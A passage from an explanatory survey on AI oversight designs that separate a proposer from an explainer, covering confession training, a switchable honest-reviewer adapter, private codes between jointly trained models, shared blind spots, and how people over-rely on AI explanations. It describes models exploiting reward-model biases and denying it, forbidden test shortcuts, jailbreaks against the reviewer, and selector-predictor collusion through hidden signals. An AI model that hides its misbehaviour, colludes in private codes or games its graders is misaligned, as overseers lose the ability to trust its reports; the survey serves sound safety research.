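A developer can instead keep one model and separate only the rewards. In December 2025, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. The model answers as usual, then writes a report on how it behaved. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report affects the reward for the answer.

To see why the separation matters, suppose a model has passed a programming test by taking a forbidden shortcut, which earned it a reward of 1. An honest report also earns 1, and a grader catches a false denial with probability *d*. If a confession or a failed denial also cancelled the reward for the answer, the model could expect:

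| | Confess | Deny | Confessing pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report affects the answer's reward | 1 | 2(1 − *d*) | *d* is above one half |
| Separate rewards | 2 | 2 − *d* | *d* is above zero |

With separate rewards, even a weak grader gives the model an incentive to confess. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect holds whenever confessing would otherwise lower the model's reward. The grader must also penalise false confessions, or the model could score well by confessing to everything.

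Separating the rewards doesn't discourage the shortcut, which still earns its full reward. If developers later use the reports to decide which answers to penalise, an honest report can again reduce the model's reward. Confessions are therefore more useful for informing a judge than for correcting the proposer during training.

Dietz and colleagues say that models trained this way rarely failed to report their misbehaviour. They also describe a related method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, which trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models also became more willing to admit to hidden goals, which the training had not covered. Dietz and colleagues are concerned that both methods train the same weights the model uses for its ordinary answers, so honesty training could in theory make those answers worse.

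### An honest reviewer that can be switched off

*Split Personality Training* avoids this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The main model answers with the adapter off. The developers then switch it on, and the same model reviews its own answer, marking it pass or fail. They remove the review from the conversation before the main model continues, so the reviewer cannot influence later answers.

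The training reviews need to contain information an outside reader wouldn't have. Otherwise, the adapter could learn to imitate an outside reader. Dietz and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write tasks with two versions of the instructions, one neutral and one that tempted the target model to misbehave. Claude then reviewed the responses, knowing which instructions had produced each one. This gave 28,321 training examples on 11 topics.

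The main test used a Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit a set of invented biases in its reward system, such as a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries. They had also trained it to deny doing so. An outside reviewer has no way of knowing about these biases, but the model does:

| Reviewer | Biased responses caught | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
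| The model itself, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary copy of Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the adapter on for the whole conversation | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| The model with the adapter on only for the review | 78.0% | 91.5% |

Ordinary Llama wasn't trained as a reviewer, so some of the gap may come from reviewer training rather than inside knowledge. But the written reviews often named the invented biases. In one, the model wrote that "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically", which an outsider could hardly have guessed.

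The last two rows are surprising. When the adapter is on only for the review, the reviewer can use the exact internal states that produced the answer. When it is on throughout, the model must process the conversation again, which slightly changes its internal states. The second method takes more computation, but it was more accurate. Dietz and colleagues suggest that it lets the adapter amplify signs of misbehaviour while the model rereads the answer. The information needed for this test, the list of biases, may also be stored in the model's weights and not depend on the exact states behind any one answer.

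The reviewer had trouble with invented statistics unless its training covered them. Dietz and colleagues think a model may produce a false figure without representing it as false, so there would be no hidden knowledge to reveal. The adapter also sometimes described an exploit correctly but passed the answer anyway, on the grounds that the exploit was legitimate in that case.

### Separate weights or separate rewards

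The designs differ in what they can know, what they cost and how closely they tie the explainer to the proposer's aims:

| Explainer | Information about the proposer's choice | Main extra cost | Connection to the proposer's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | The written solution and past behaviour | Running a second model | None through the weights |
| Activation reader | Internal states, read with frequent errors | Training a reader and running it on many activations | Usually starts as a copy of the proposer |
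| Switchable adapter | Much of what the proposer's weights contain | Processing the conversation again | Uses the proposer's weights, with separate training on top |
| Same model, separate rewards | Potentially everything the proposer can report | Writing and grading a report | Both rewards change the same weights |

One advantage of a shared model is that its explanations can change along with its behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints and other cues affected its answers. The training explanations described the original model, whose behaviour drifted slightly during training despite a penalty to keep it close to the original. When the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks, though the training data never described it. Without the penalty,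 the model's behaviour drifted further and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

An unrelated explainer trained on an earlier version of the proposer would have no such way to adjust as the proposer changes. Activation readers can handle some changes, since both the oracles and the NLAs worked on modified copies of the models they were trained to read.

The mechanism behind this advantage is also a reason for caution. Guo and colleagues found that internal changes that altered the model's answer tended to alter its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that answering and explaining use much of the same machinery. If training on answers teaches the model to present itself favourably, the habit could carry over into its explanations, even though no reward links the two. This risk is plausible but was not tested in the study, which examined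 how closely explanations followed behaviour.

An adapter offers partial protection. Training on answers doesn't change the adapter, and in the Llama test it overcame a habit of denial the model had learned in earlier training. But that model's deception was artificial, and Dietz and colleagues haven't tested models that behave well to avoid being retrained.

The researchers did test whether manipulating the main model would also corrupt the reviewer. In 30 attempts aimed only at the main model, the reviewer never approved a harmful answer. When an automated attacker targeted the reviewer, it succeeded after about four tries on average. Starting the review with "I note I am being jailbroken" stopped all 50 further attempts on one model, but no wording they tried made the other model any safer.

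## How the incentive to persuade returns after the split

An explainer can help bad solutions get past the judge even when its own reward is hard to game. The incentive to persuade can return through the proposals, through training the two systems together, or through how developers choose which explainer to keep. This incentive does more damage when the two systems overlook the same mistakes.

### Proposals that need no pitch

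The split removes the proposer's argument for its proposal, but the judge still sees the proposal. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators judged programs instead of arguments, and training still made the wrong programs harder to catch.

When a question has no known answer, a proposer has to learn from people's choices what they want. People choose best after the explainer has helped them, so those choices look like the best training data. But training the proposer on those choices again teaches it to win acceptance.

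Suppose proposals come in three kinds (the figures are invented):

- Sound proposals have a few drawbacks, which the explainer reports. The judge accepts 80% of them.
- Some proposals have a serious flaw that the explainer catches. The judge accepts 10% of them.
- Others have a serious flaw that the explainer misses. The judge hears of hardly any drawbacks and accepts 95% of them.

In each round, the developers train the proposer to imitate the proposals that the judge accepted in the round before:

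| Rounds of training | Sound | Flaw the explainer catches | Flaw the explainer misses | Proposals the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 56% |
| 1 | 85% | 6% | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 68% | 0% | 32% | 85% |
| 20 | 28% | 0% | 72% | 91% |

In the first round, the explainer exposes bad proposals and the proposer makes fewer of them, as the designers of the split would hope. Later rounds undo this gain while the acceptance rate keeps rising, even though the explainer is honest and never changes. Its honesty contributes to the reversal, because the explainer discloses the drawbacks of sound proposals, and proposals whose flaws it missed look better by comparison.

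A better explainer only delays the decline. If a tenth as many of the first proposals had a flaw the explainer missed, the decline would come roughly 13 rounds later. The pressure disappears only if the judge accepts such proposals no more often than sound ones.

Under the 2020 proposal's rule, the proposer would never interact with the people whose choices it predicts. In the example, that amounts to stopping after one round. The proposer still learns the bias in the first batch of choices, so 8% of its proposals have a missed flaw instead of 5%. But it can't keep trying new proposals on the judge to learn which flaws the judge misses.

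The rule works less well for a proposer that searches for whatever people are most likely to pick. If people in the data most often picked proposals with no visible drawbacks, such a proposer will produce those even if it has never interacted with the judge. The rule is also easy to break by accident. A company that trains each new version on customers' reactions to the last one has restored the feedback loop, with product releases in place of training rounds.

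The 2020 proposal limits the proposer to problems that people can assess, but the explainer is meant to widen that range. People can make informed choices about the newly assessable problems only with the explainer's help, so their choices reflect its blind spots. When answers can be checked, developers can avoid this by training the proposer on correctness and then freezing it, as Kim and Lee did.

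### Private codes between jointly trained models

If the proposer and the explainer train together for a shared reward, they can learn to exchange signals that mean nothing to the judge. The longest record of this comes from selective rationalization, a line of research on text classifiers. In the standard design, which Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced in 2016, one network (the selector) picks a few words from a text and another (the predictor) classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words therefore look like the reason for the classification. Training rewards both networks for correct classifications and penalises long or scattered selections.

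*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the selector reads the whole text and can work out the label itself. It could then pick the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor would be right every time based only on which word it received, and a human reader would learn nothing. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes a version in which the selector picks a single comma for one class and a single full stop for the other.

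Such a code can develop without anyone intending it. Suppose that, by chance, the selector picks full stops slightly more often from positive reviews than from negative ones. The predictor learns to treat a full stop as a weak sign of a positive review. The selector then gets more reward for picking full stops from positive reviews and commas from negative ones, which makes the sign more reliable. This continues until punctuation alone determines every prediction.

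Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) analysed this loop in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* and stressed that the data need not be biased. Full stops can be equally common in both kinds of review and become informative only through how the selector picks them. In one beer review that they admit cherry-picking, the selector chose a full stop as the reason for a positive verdict.

They also trained a predictor on random tenths of each review. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a predictor trained on full reviews correctly classified only about 58% of the same snippets. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so some of its training accuracy probably came from memorisation.

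Yu and colleagues found that telling the selector the answer makes the problem worse. They gave it the label that an ordinary classifier had predicted from the full text, and then trained a separate classifier on the words the selector had left out. If the selector had picked the real evidence, the leftover words should have been of little use:

| How the words were selected (reviews of a beer's appearance) | Accuracy from the selected words | Accuracy from the leftover words |
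|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Standard selector | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Selector that knows the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with a third network as a check | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The informed selector was as accurate as a classifier that read the whole text (87.1%), but it left more of the evidence unselected than random selection did. The same could happen in designs where the explainer sees the proposer's answer, as a translator does. The third network in the last row predicts the label from the leftover words, and training penalises the selector when that prediction is correct. Adding this network lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

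Training the networks separately helps but may not be enough. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tried to predict a model's decisions from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. On film reviews, where guessing would give 50%, their accuracy was 69.1% for the standard design and 54.2% for one that trains the selector and the predictor separately. On news stories, where guessing would give 25%, it was 41.4% and 35.4%. They note that this doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions. Useful sentences may tend to appear in certain places.

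They also describe a failure that involves no code. A reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", which often appears in negative reviews in its data, but passes on the word "disappointed". The predictor also classifies the review as negative, as would most readers. A test for strange signals would find nothing, because "disappointed" is a good reason for that classification, even though it isn't the reason the selector used.

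The proposed remedy is to have the predictor decide from the full text first. The selector then looks for words that lead the predictor to the same verdict, so it can't steer the decision or reduce its accuracy. But the selected words are evidence for a decision already made. They may be useful to someone studying the classifier, but they would give a one-sided case to a judge who has yet to accept or reject a proposal.

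Better language models haven't solved the problem. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) argues that rewarding accuracy can't rule out a shared code once both networks are powerful enough to develop one. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that its selector and classifier colluded in most cases, usually through the position of the selected text.

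Liu and colleagues had some success with an attacker, a network that selects words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats full stops as a sign of praise, the attacker can make it label a negative review positive by selecting a full stop. Training then makes the predictor treat the attacker's selections as uninformative. On reviews of appearance, with about 10% of the words selected, the F1 score for agreement with the words people had marked rose from 48.8 to 57.8 out of 100, and accuracy rose from 79.7% to 82.8%. These results come from a single random seed, but they suggest that preventing such codes doesn't always reduce accuracy.

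### The same failure in activation readers

The verbalizer and the reconstructor of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) also train together. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that nothing in the training objective keeps the descriptions readable or related to the activation's content. They instead rely on starting both models' training with ordinary written summaries, and on a penalty for the verbalizer drifting from its starting point.

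*Train the Model, Not the Reader* looked for codes in small artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where every fact was known. It found them in all five standard training runs, where the verbalizer made false claims that the reconstructor relied on. With an independently trained reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

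Rewarding a verbalizer for claims that mattered to the reconstruction mostly changed how it arranged its sentences. The fix that worked was to train the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. New verbalizers then described those facts almost perfectly, and the codes disappeared. The training barely worsened ordinary language prediction, but in a small pretrained model the verbalizer still stated the chosen facts correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. This training also changes the proposer, so developers would have to do it before freezing the proposer.

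The usual measure of an NLA's quality can't detect a code. Denamganaï (2026) proves this with a relabelling argument in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "red" and "blue" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing. The reconstruction is as good as before, but every human reader is wrong about the colours.

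Denamganaï then tested two publicly released NLAs. An AI judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from among up to eight false ones that differed from it in one or two details. Denamganaï also gave the judge evidence from an unrelated conversation, to measure how well it could guess from the accounts alone. The correct transcript closed 92% to 100% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, while the NLA's description closed 12% for one model and about 25% for the other.

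Private codes were not the main reason the descriptions failed to separate true accounts from similar false ones. An unrelated reconstructor got as much from the first NLA's descriptions as the original one did. The second NLA showed signs of a private code, but the descriptions from both had this problem. Denamganaï attributes it to training, which never requires a description to rule out a false alternative. An independent reader is therefore a good test for codes, but an explainer can pass it and still give a judge little help.

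### Models that make the same mistakes

Separate training doesn't help with misconceptions that both systems start with. Suppose a proposer is wrong on 30% of problems. If the explainer misses 20% of those errors, 6% of all proposals are wrong and carry no warning. If the explainer shares many of the proposer's misconceptions and misses 60% of the errors, this rises to 18%. These misses occur without any reward for persuasion, but if the proposer later learns from the judge's choices, the shared misconceptions give it many more missed flaws to exploit.

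Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure this overlap. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the probability that they would agree if they had their actual accuracies but made their errors independently, spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 0.653. If they agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1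 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this was justified, since the models most similar to a good judge also tend to be accurate. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

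An explainer from another company is the natural remedy, but it may become less effective as models become more accurate. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that the more accurate models made more similar errors. The study is correlational, measures similarity with multiple-choice questions and covers models from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for current systems.

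Newer results are consistent with shared blind spots but don't isolate their effect. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, each critic was the same model as the proposer, and the critics endorsed many wrong answers. The experiment included no critics from other model families, so it's unclear how many of those errors an unrelated model would have caught. Denamganaï chose an AI judge from a different family than the model that wrote the accounts, because earlier studies had found that models favour their own text.

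Several different advisers may do better than one. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that a user who consults competing AI systems with different goals can do about as well as with a perfectly aligned one, if some weighted average of their goals comes close to the user's own. If one adviser gives too much weight to cost and another to speed, some average of their goals may match the user's, but no average will if both give too much weight to cost. The benefit therefore depends on whether the advisers' biases differ in direction, which a change of supplier doesn't guarantee.

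### Choosing the explainer that users like

Developers usually train several versions of a system and release one. If they release the explainer with the highest user ratings, they select for pleasing people, even if no version was trained to please anyone.

Suppose an explainer's rating is the sum of how helpful and how pleasing it is, and that candidates vary twice as much in how pleasing they are as in how helpful they are. If the two qualities are unrelated and normally distributed, the top-rated of 20 candidates will on average be 0.84 standard deviations more helpful than a typical one. Choosing the most helpful candidate instead would raise that to 1.87.

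The result is worse if helpful explainers tend to be less pleasant, which is plausible when helping means pointing out problems. If the correlation between helpfulness and pleasantness is below −0.5, the top-rated explainer is on average less helpful than one picked at random.

The simulated shop illustrates how this could happen. Straight after the conversation, people rated the misleading assistant slightly higher than the honest one. The difference was too small to mean much, but a developer who released whichever assistant was rated higher would still have chosen the misleading one, even though its customers regretted their purchases far more often.

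Researchers can make the same mistake when they evaluate explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that studies often score an explanation by how closely it resembles one a person would give, or by asking people what they think of it. Both methods measure plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg argue is better seen as a goal of the explainer than as a quality of the explanation. The recipient wants to understand the decision and has no interest in being persuaded.

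The alternative is to choose the explainer that most often leads judges to accept right proposals and reject wrong ones. Denamganaï's control, in which some judges receive an explanation of an unrelated proposal, would be useful here too. Those judges' accuracy shows how much people can tell from the proposal alone, and the explainer gets credit only for any improvement on that. Customers may still prefer a competitor's more agreeable explainer, and no internal test prevents that.

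### What the remedies require

| Remedy | What developers need | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the proposer before anyone sees its proposals with explanations | Known answers, or choices that people made without its influence | The proposer can't learn from use, and each retraining on users' choices reopens the loop |
| Separate rewards and training data for the two systems | Two sets of problems, and an independent reader to test for codes | Less data for each system, and sometimes a little accuracy |
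| Different model families | Two capable models whose errors developers have compared | Some inside information about the proposer, and the expense of a second model |
| Choosing the explainer by judges' accuracy | Right and wrong proposals whose status developers know | Many more human judgements than a rating scheme needs |

Separate data would also give the explainer more practice with wrong proposals, which Kim and Lee's translator probably lacked.

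The human judgements are probably the largest recurring expense. If judges reach 80% accuracy with one explainer and 75% with another, developers need about 1,100 independent judgements for each explainer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Users supply ratings for free, so it is tempting to use those instead.

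## How people respond to explanations from a system with no stake

An explainer can persuade people even if its training never rewarded it for getting solutions accepted. People may take a fluent explanation as a sign that the solution is good, whatever the explainer was trained to optimise. Researchers can measure how much of the persuasive effect remains with such an explainer by showing people right and wrong solutions, with and without an explanation.

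### Measuring whether an explanation informs

Suppose judges who see only the solutions accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, while judges who also read an explanation accept 85% and 60%. The gap between the two rates falls from 40 points to 25, so the explanations have made judges more likely to accept solutions but worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

Explanations can raise judges' overall accuracy while making them worse at catching errors. If half the solutions are right, explanations lower accuracy from 70% to 62.5%. But if 90% are right, they raise it from 78% to 80.5%, because there are too few wrong solutions for the extra mistakes to outweigh the gains on right ones. With these acceptance rates, explanations raise accuracy whenever more than 80% of the solutions are right. A developer who tests an explainer alongside a good proposer could therefore conclude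 that the explainer helps, even though judges miss more errors with it.

The gap can also be misleading, because it shrinks as acceptance approaches 100% even if the judges have only become more lenient. Under the standard statistical model of such decisions, judges who had only become more lenient would accept about 91% of the right solutions when they accepted 60% of the wrong ones. The judges in the example accept only 85% of the right ones, so they have also become worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

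In an early experiment of this kind, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gave people three tasks and an AI assistant about as accurate as they were. The assistant's advice improved their results, but its explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. Accepting an AI's wrong answer is called over-reliance, and rejecting its right answer is called under-reliance.

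*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports more hopeful results, from experiments in which explanations did reduce over-reliance. In its account, the effect depends on effort, because people have a reason to check an explanation if checking it is much easier than doing the task themselves. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 by hand is tedious, but anyone can confirm that they are 89 and 97 with one multiplication. When a solution is hard to check, though, its explanation may be almost as hard.

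### Longer explanations, more confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a language model's explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was right. People scored about 0.6 at telling right answers from wrong ones for each of three models, where guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so these probabilities contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

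A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. The longest typically ran 64 to 115 words. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, a difference too small to be meaningful. Nobody had trained these models to persuade people to accept the answers in the experiment. But commercial models have usually learned from human ratings, so their default style may already reflect what people like.

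Wording also affected people's confidence, but this effect was useful. The models had written versions that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues counted only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were noticeably more accurate.

People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, however. They could see that an answer was doubtful but rarely knew a better one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A judge who only has to accept or reject a solution might benefit more, since they don't need to find a better one.

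### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared different kinds of explanation in more detail. They had people check the accuracy of sentences that the company's chatbot had written for real users. People could get help from an AI fact-checker, which split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

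The fact-checker had little stake, because it assessed text it hadn't written and had learned by imitating fact-checks that people wrote. The researchers generated 50 fact-checks of each sentence, kept those that agreed with the majority verdict, and showed people the one that scored highest on a model of trained raters' preferences. This could favour fact-checks that read well, which may have reintroduced some persuasion.

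Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. Jain and colleagues then focused on the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right about only 60.5% of these, so human judgement could help more.

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated these sentences. One group had no help, and the others each saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Search results and selected quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. No other version significantly improved accuracy, including the one that added reasoning and a verdict, which reached 69.8%.

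The difference is clearer when the results are split by whether the fact-checker's verdict was right:

| What people saw | Agreed with the verdict when it was right | Agreed with the verdict when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71% | 39% | 33 points |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 36% | 43 points |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 55% | about 31 points |

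(The study reports accuracy. These figures count every mistake about a wrong verdict as agreement with it, and the 55% follows from the group's overall accuracy.)

With quotations, the gap between how often people agreed with the fact-checker when it was right and when it was wrong grew by 10 points. Adding the reasoning and verdict made people agree more often in both cases, and the gap returned to about its original size. The system had no reward for persuading these people, but it still led them to accept many more of its mistakes.

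Warnings didn't prevent this, though both the instructions and the display told participants that the fact-checker could make mistakes. Low confidence scores didn't prevent it either. The scores on these sentences ranged from 50% to 62%, yet people who saw only a verdict and its score did significantly worse than unassisted people when the verdict was wrong. This seems hard to reconcile with the finding that people respond sensibly to "I am not sure". Perhaps people see a number beside a definite verdict as support for it, but don't see support in a sentence that opens with doubt.

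The evidence against showing reasoning and a verdict is stronger than the evidence for showing quotations. The harm when the verdict was wrong was highly significant (p < 0.001). The overall benefit of quotations was less significant (p = 0.023), and one such result could easily arise by chance when comparing nine kinds of assistance.

A later round with more practised participants supports this reading. Participants without assistance got 74.1% of the difficult sentences right, and quotations no longer helped. The fact-checker's full output, including its confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep adapting the assistance as people's skills change.

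People can also ignore an explainer entirely. One group saw two complete fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. They did no better than the unassisted group when the fact-checker's main verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. This was a weak test of debate, because this version had twice as much text as any other and the fact-checker wasn't trained to argue both sides.

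### Miller's proposal to recommend nothing

Two years earlier, the computer scientist Tim Miller had argued for withholding recommendations as a general principle in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He imagines two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always says what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering, gives you the evidence for and against it, and never offers an answer. Miller thinks most explainable AI resembles Bluster and proposes building systems that resemble Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

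His main example is a doctor diagnosing a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system removes the unlikely ones and leaves three, without ranking them. The doctor picks one to examine, perhaps basal cell carcinoma. The system reports that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine another diagnosis in the same way.

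Miller expects this to work better because people cannot defer to a recommendation they never receive, and because the procedure resembles how experts decide. They form a hypothesis early and then test it. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better.

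The proposal fits well with separating the proposer from the explainer. The proposer can supply the options, and an explainer that recommends none of them has no recommendation to defend. The explainer could still mislead the judge through its choice of evidence.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea by asking people whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. The system calculated how strongly each feature of the house supported each price:

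weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this price) / P(feature | any other price)]

For instance, if 60% of low-priced houses are old and 20% of the others are, being old triples the odds that a house's price is low. The logarithm of 3 is positive, so being old counts as evidence for a low price. A negative logarithm would count as evidence against it.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. The first saw the system's prediction and the evidence about it, the second saw only that evidence, and the third saw the evidence for and against all three prices with no prediction. The third group made the best decisions. They were less likely than the first group to follow the system when it was wrong, but slightly more likely to ignore it when it was right.

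These results favour Miller's proposal, but the explanations contained almost nothing that could persuade by style, because the evidence was a set of weights from a simple statistical model. A language model also selects which points to mention and how to phrase them, and either choice can reveal which answer it would recommend.

### Several answers from a language model

Two studies from 2026 tested part of Miller's proposal by having a language model present several answers and a case for each. Neither study had the model list the evidence against each answer, which is also part of the proposal.

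In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, to difficult questions on which the model was unsure. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. People gained 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it had answered incorrectly. They tended to fix on the first answer they saw and discount the second, even when the second was right.

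Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, designed their version to prevent this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three answers with reasons, in random order and with no confidence scores. The study also tested a method in which Gemini 3 Flash divided each task into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. In all, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items, including tests of whether an AI was being deceptive or a robot's plan was unsafe. The researchers took the most common answer among three people and compared its accuracy with and without help:

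| Help people received | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three answers with reasons | 76% → 84% | 37% → 21% |
| A task divided into parts, many already filled in | 78% → 89% | 36% → 22% |

Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with several answers and 64.5% with divided tasks, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. On detailed robot plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with several answers and 84.9% with divided tasks.

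People still followed the model's ranking when it was hidden from them. Where the model's preferred answer was wrong and one of its alternatives was right, only 11% of people who chose a listed answer picked the right one on a set of questions about deception, and 16% on a set about which reply a user would prefer. This may be because the model wrote a better case for the answer it preferred.

In one item, an AI trader bought shares after an insider tip and sent its manager a report that acknowledged the tip. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive, and all three unassisted people agreed. The three people who saw an argument for each answer all called it deceptive, though they were less confident than the unassisted group.

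The assistance may not fully explain the drop in corrections. Shi and colleagues recruited the groups in separate rounds and cannot show that they assigned people at random. The assisting models also had no web search, which may help explain why several answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on one set of factual questions. Still, both methods produced the same pattern, which matches the effect of showing reasoning and a verdict in the DeepMind experiment.

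The studies suggest that removing the incentive to persuade is not enough to stop people from deferring to explanations. Training for approval can make the problem worse, as it did for the judges in Wen and colleagues' study, but people also defer to ordinary explanations. The most important factor seems to be whether the explainer gives them a conclusion to adopt. Judges do more of the reasoning themselves when they are given quotations or weights of evidence than when they are given a written case for an answer.

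### The cost of neutral evidence

That extra work is the main objection to Miller's proposal. He concedes that evidence without a recommendation is unlikely to reduce mental effort, and that people may like it less. When he asked an audience of more than 100 which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. But he describes experiments in which people had to engage with a problem before they could see the AI's recommendation. The requirement slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked it least of the methods they tried.

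Miller therefore recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, similarly argues that the effort can be worthwhile when the decision maker is accountable for the result.

In the DeepMind experiment, every kind of assistance made people slower. They took longest with search results alone, and were still much slower with selected quotations added than with no assistance. In a follow-up round, people who received quotations rated about 15 sentences an hour, compared with 25 for unassisted people in the first round, although the first round included easier sentences.

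Spending longer didn't reliably make people more accurate. People given only search results took the most time but weren't significantly more accurate, probably because they had to find the relevant passages themselves. The quotations gave people those passages without drawing a conclusion. Shi and colleagues also found that people often spent much longer without becoming more accurate.

Paying for accuracy had little effect. Jain and colleagues offered some participants double their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. These participants worked more slowly. Without assistance, they did better on the sentences the fact-checker had got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. The bonus also didn't stop people from following wrong verdicts when they saw the fact-checker's reasoning.

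Another drawback is that people may ignore good advice. Le and colleagues describe studies in which radiologists who formed their own view first were less likely to use an AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. When a decision is routine and the AI is nearly always right, a plain recommendation may produce better results than carefully presented evidence.

Developers can limit these drawbacks by asking people only about the cases where their judgement is likely to help. Jain and colleagues let the fact-checker decide whenever it was confident and sent the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people who saw quotations. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. When unassisted people judged those sentences instead, the combination was right 89.3% of the time. But many of the people who saw quotations had practised between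 the two conditions, so experience may explain some of the difference.

Choosing well between a person's answer and an AI's depends on knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues found that choosing by confidence improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 points. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the people or the AI, whichever was more accurate. A perfect rule for choosing between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and unassisted people would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%.
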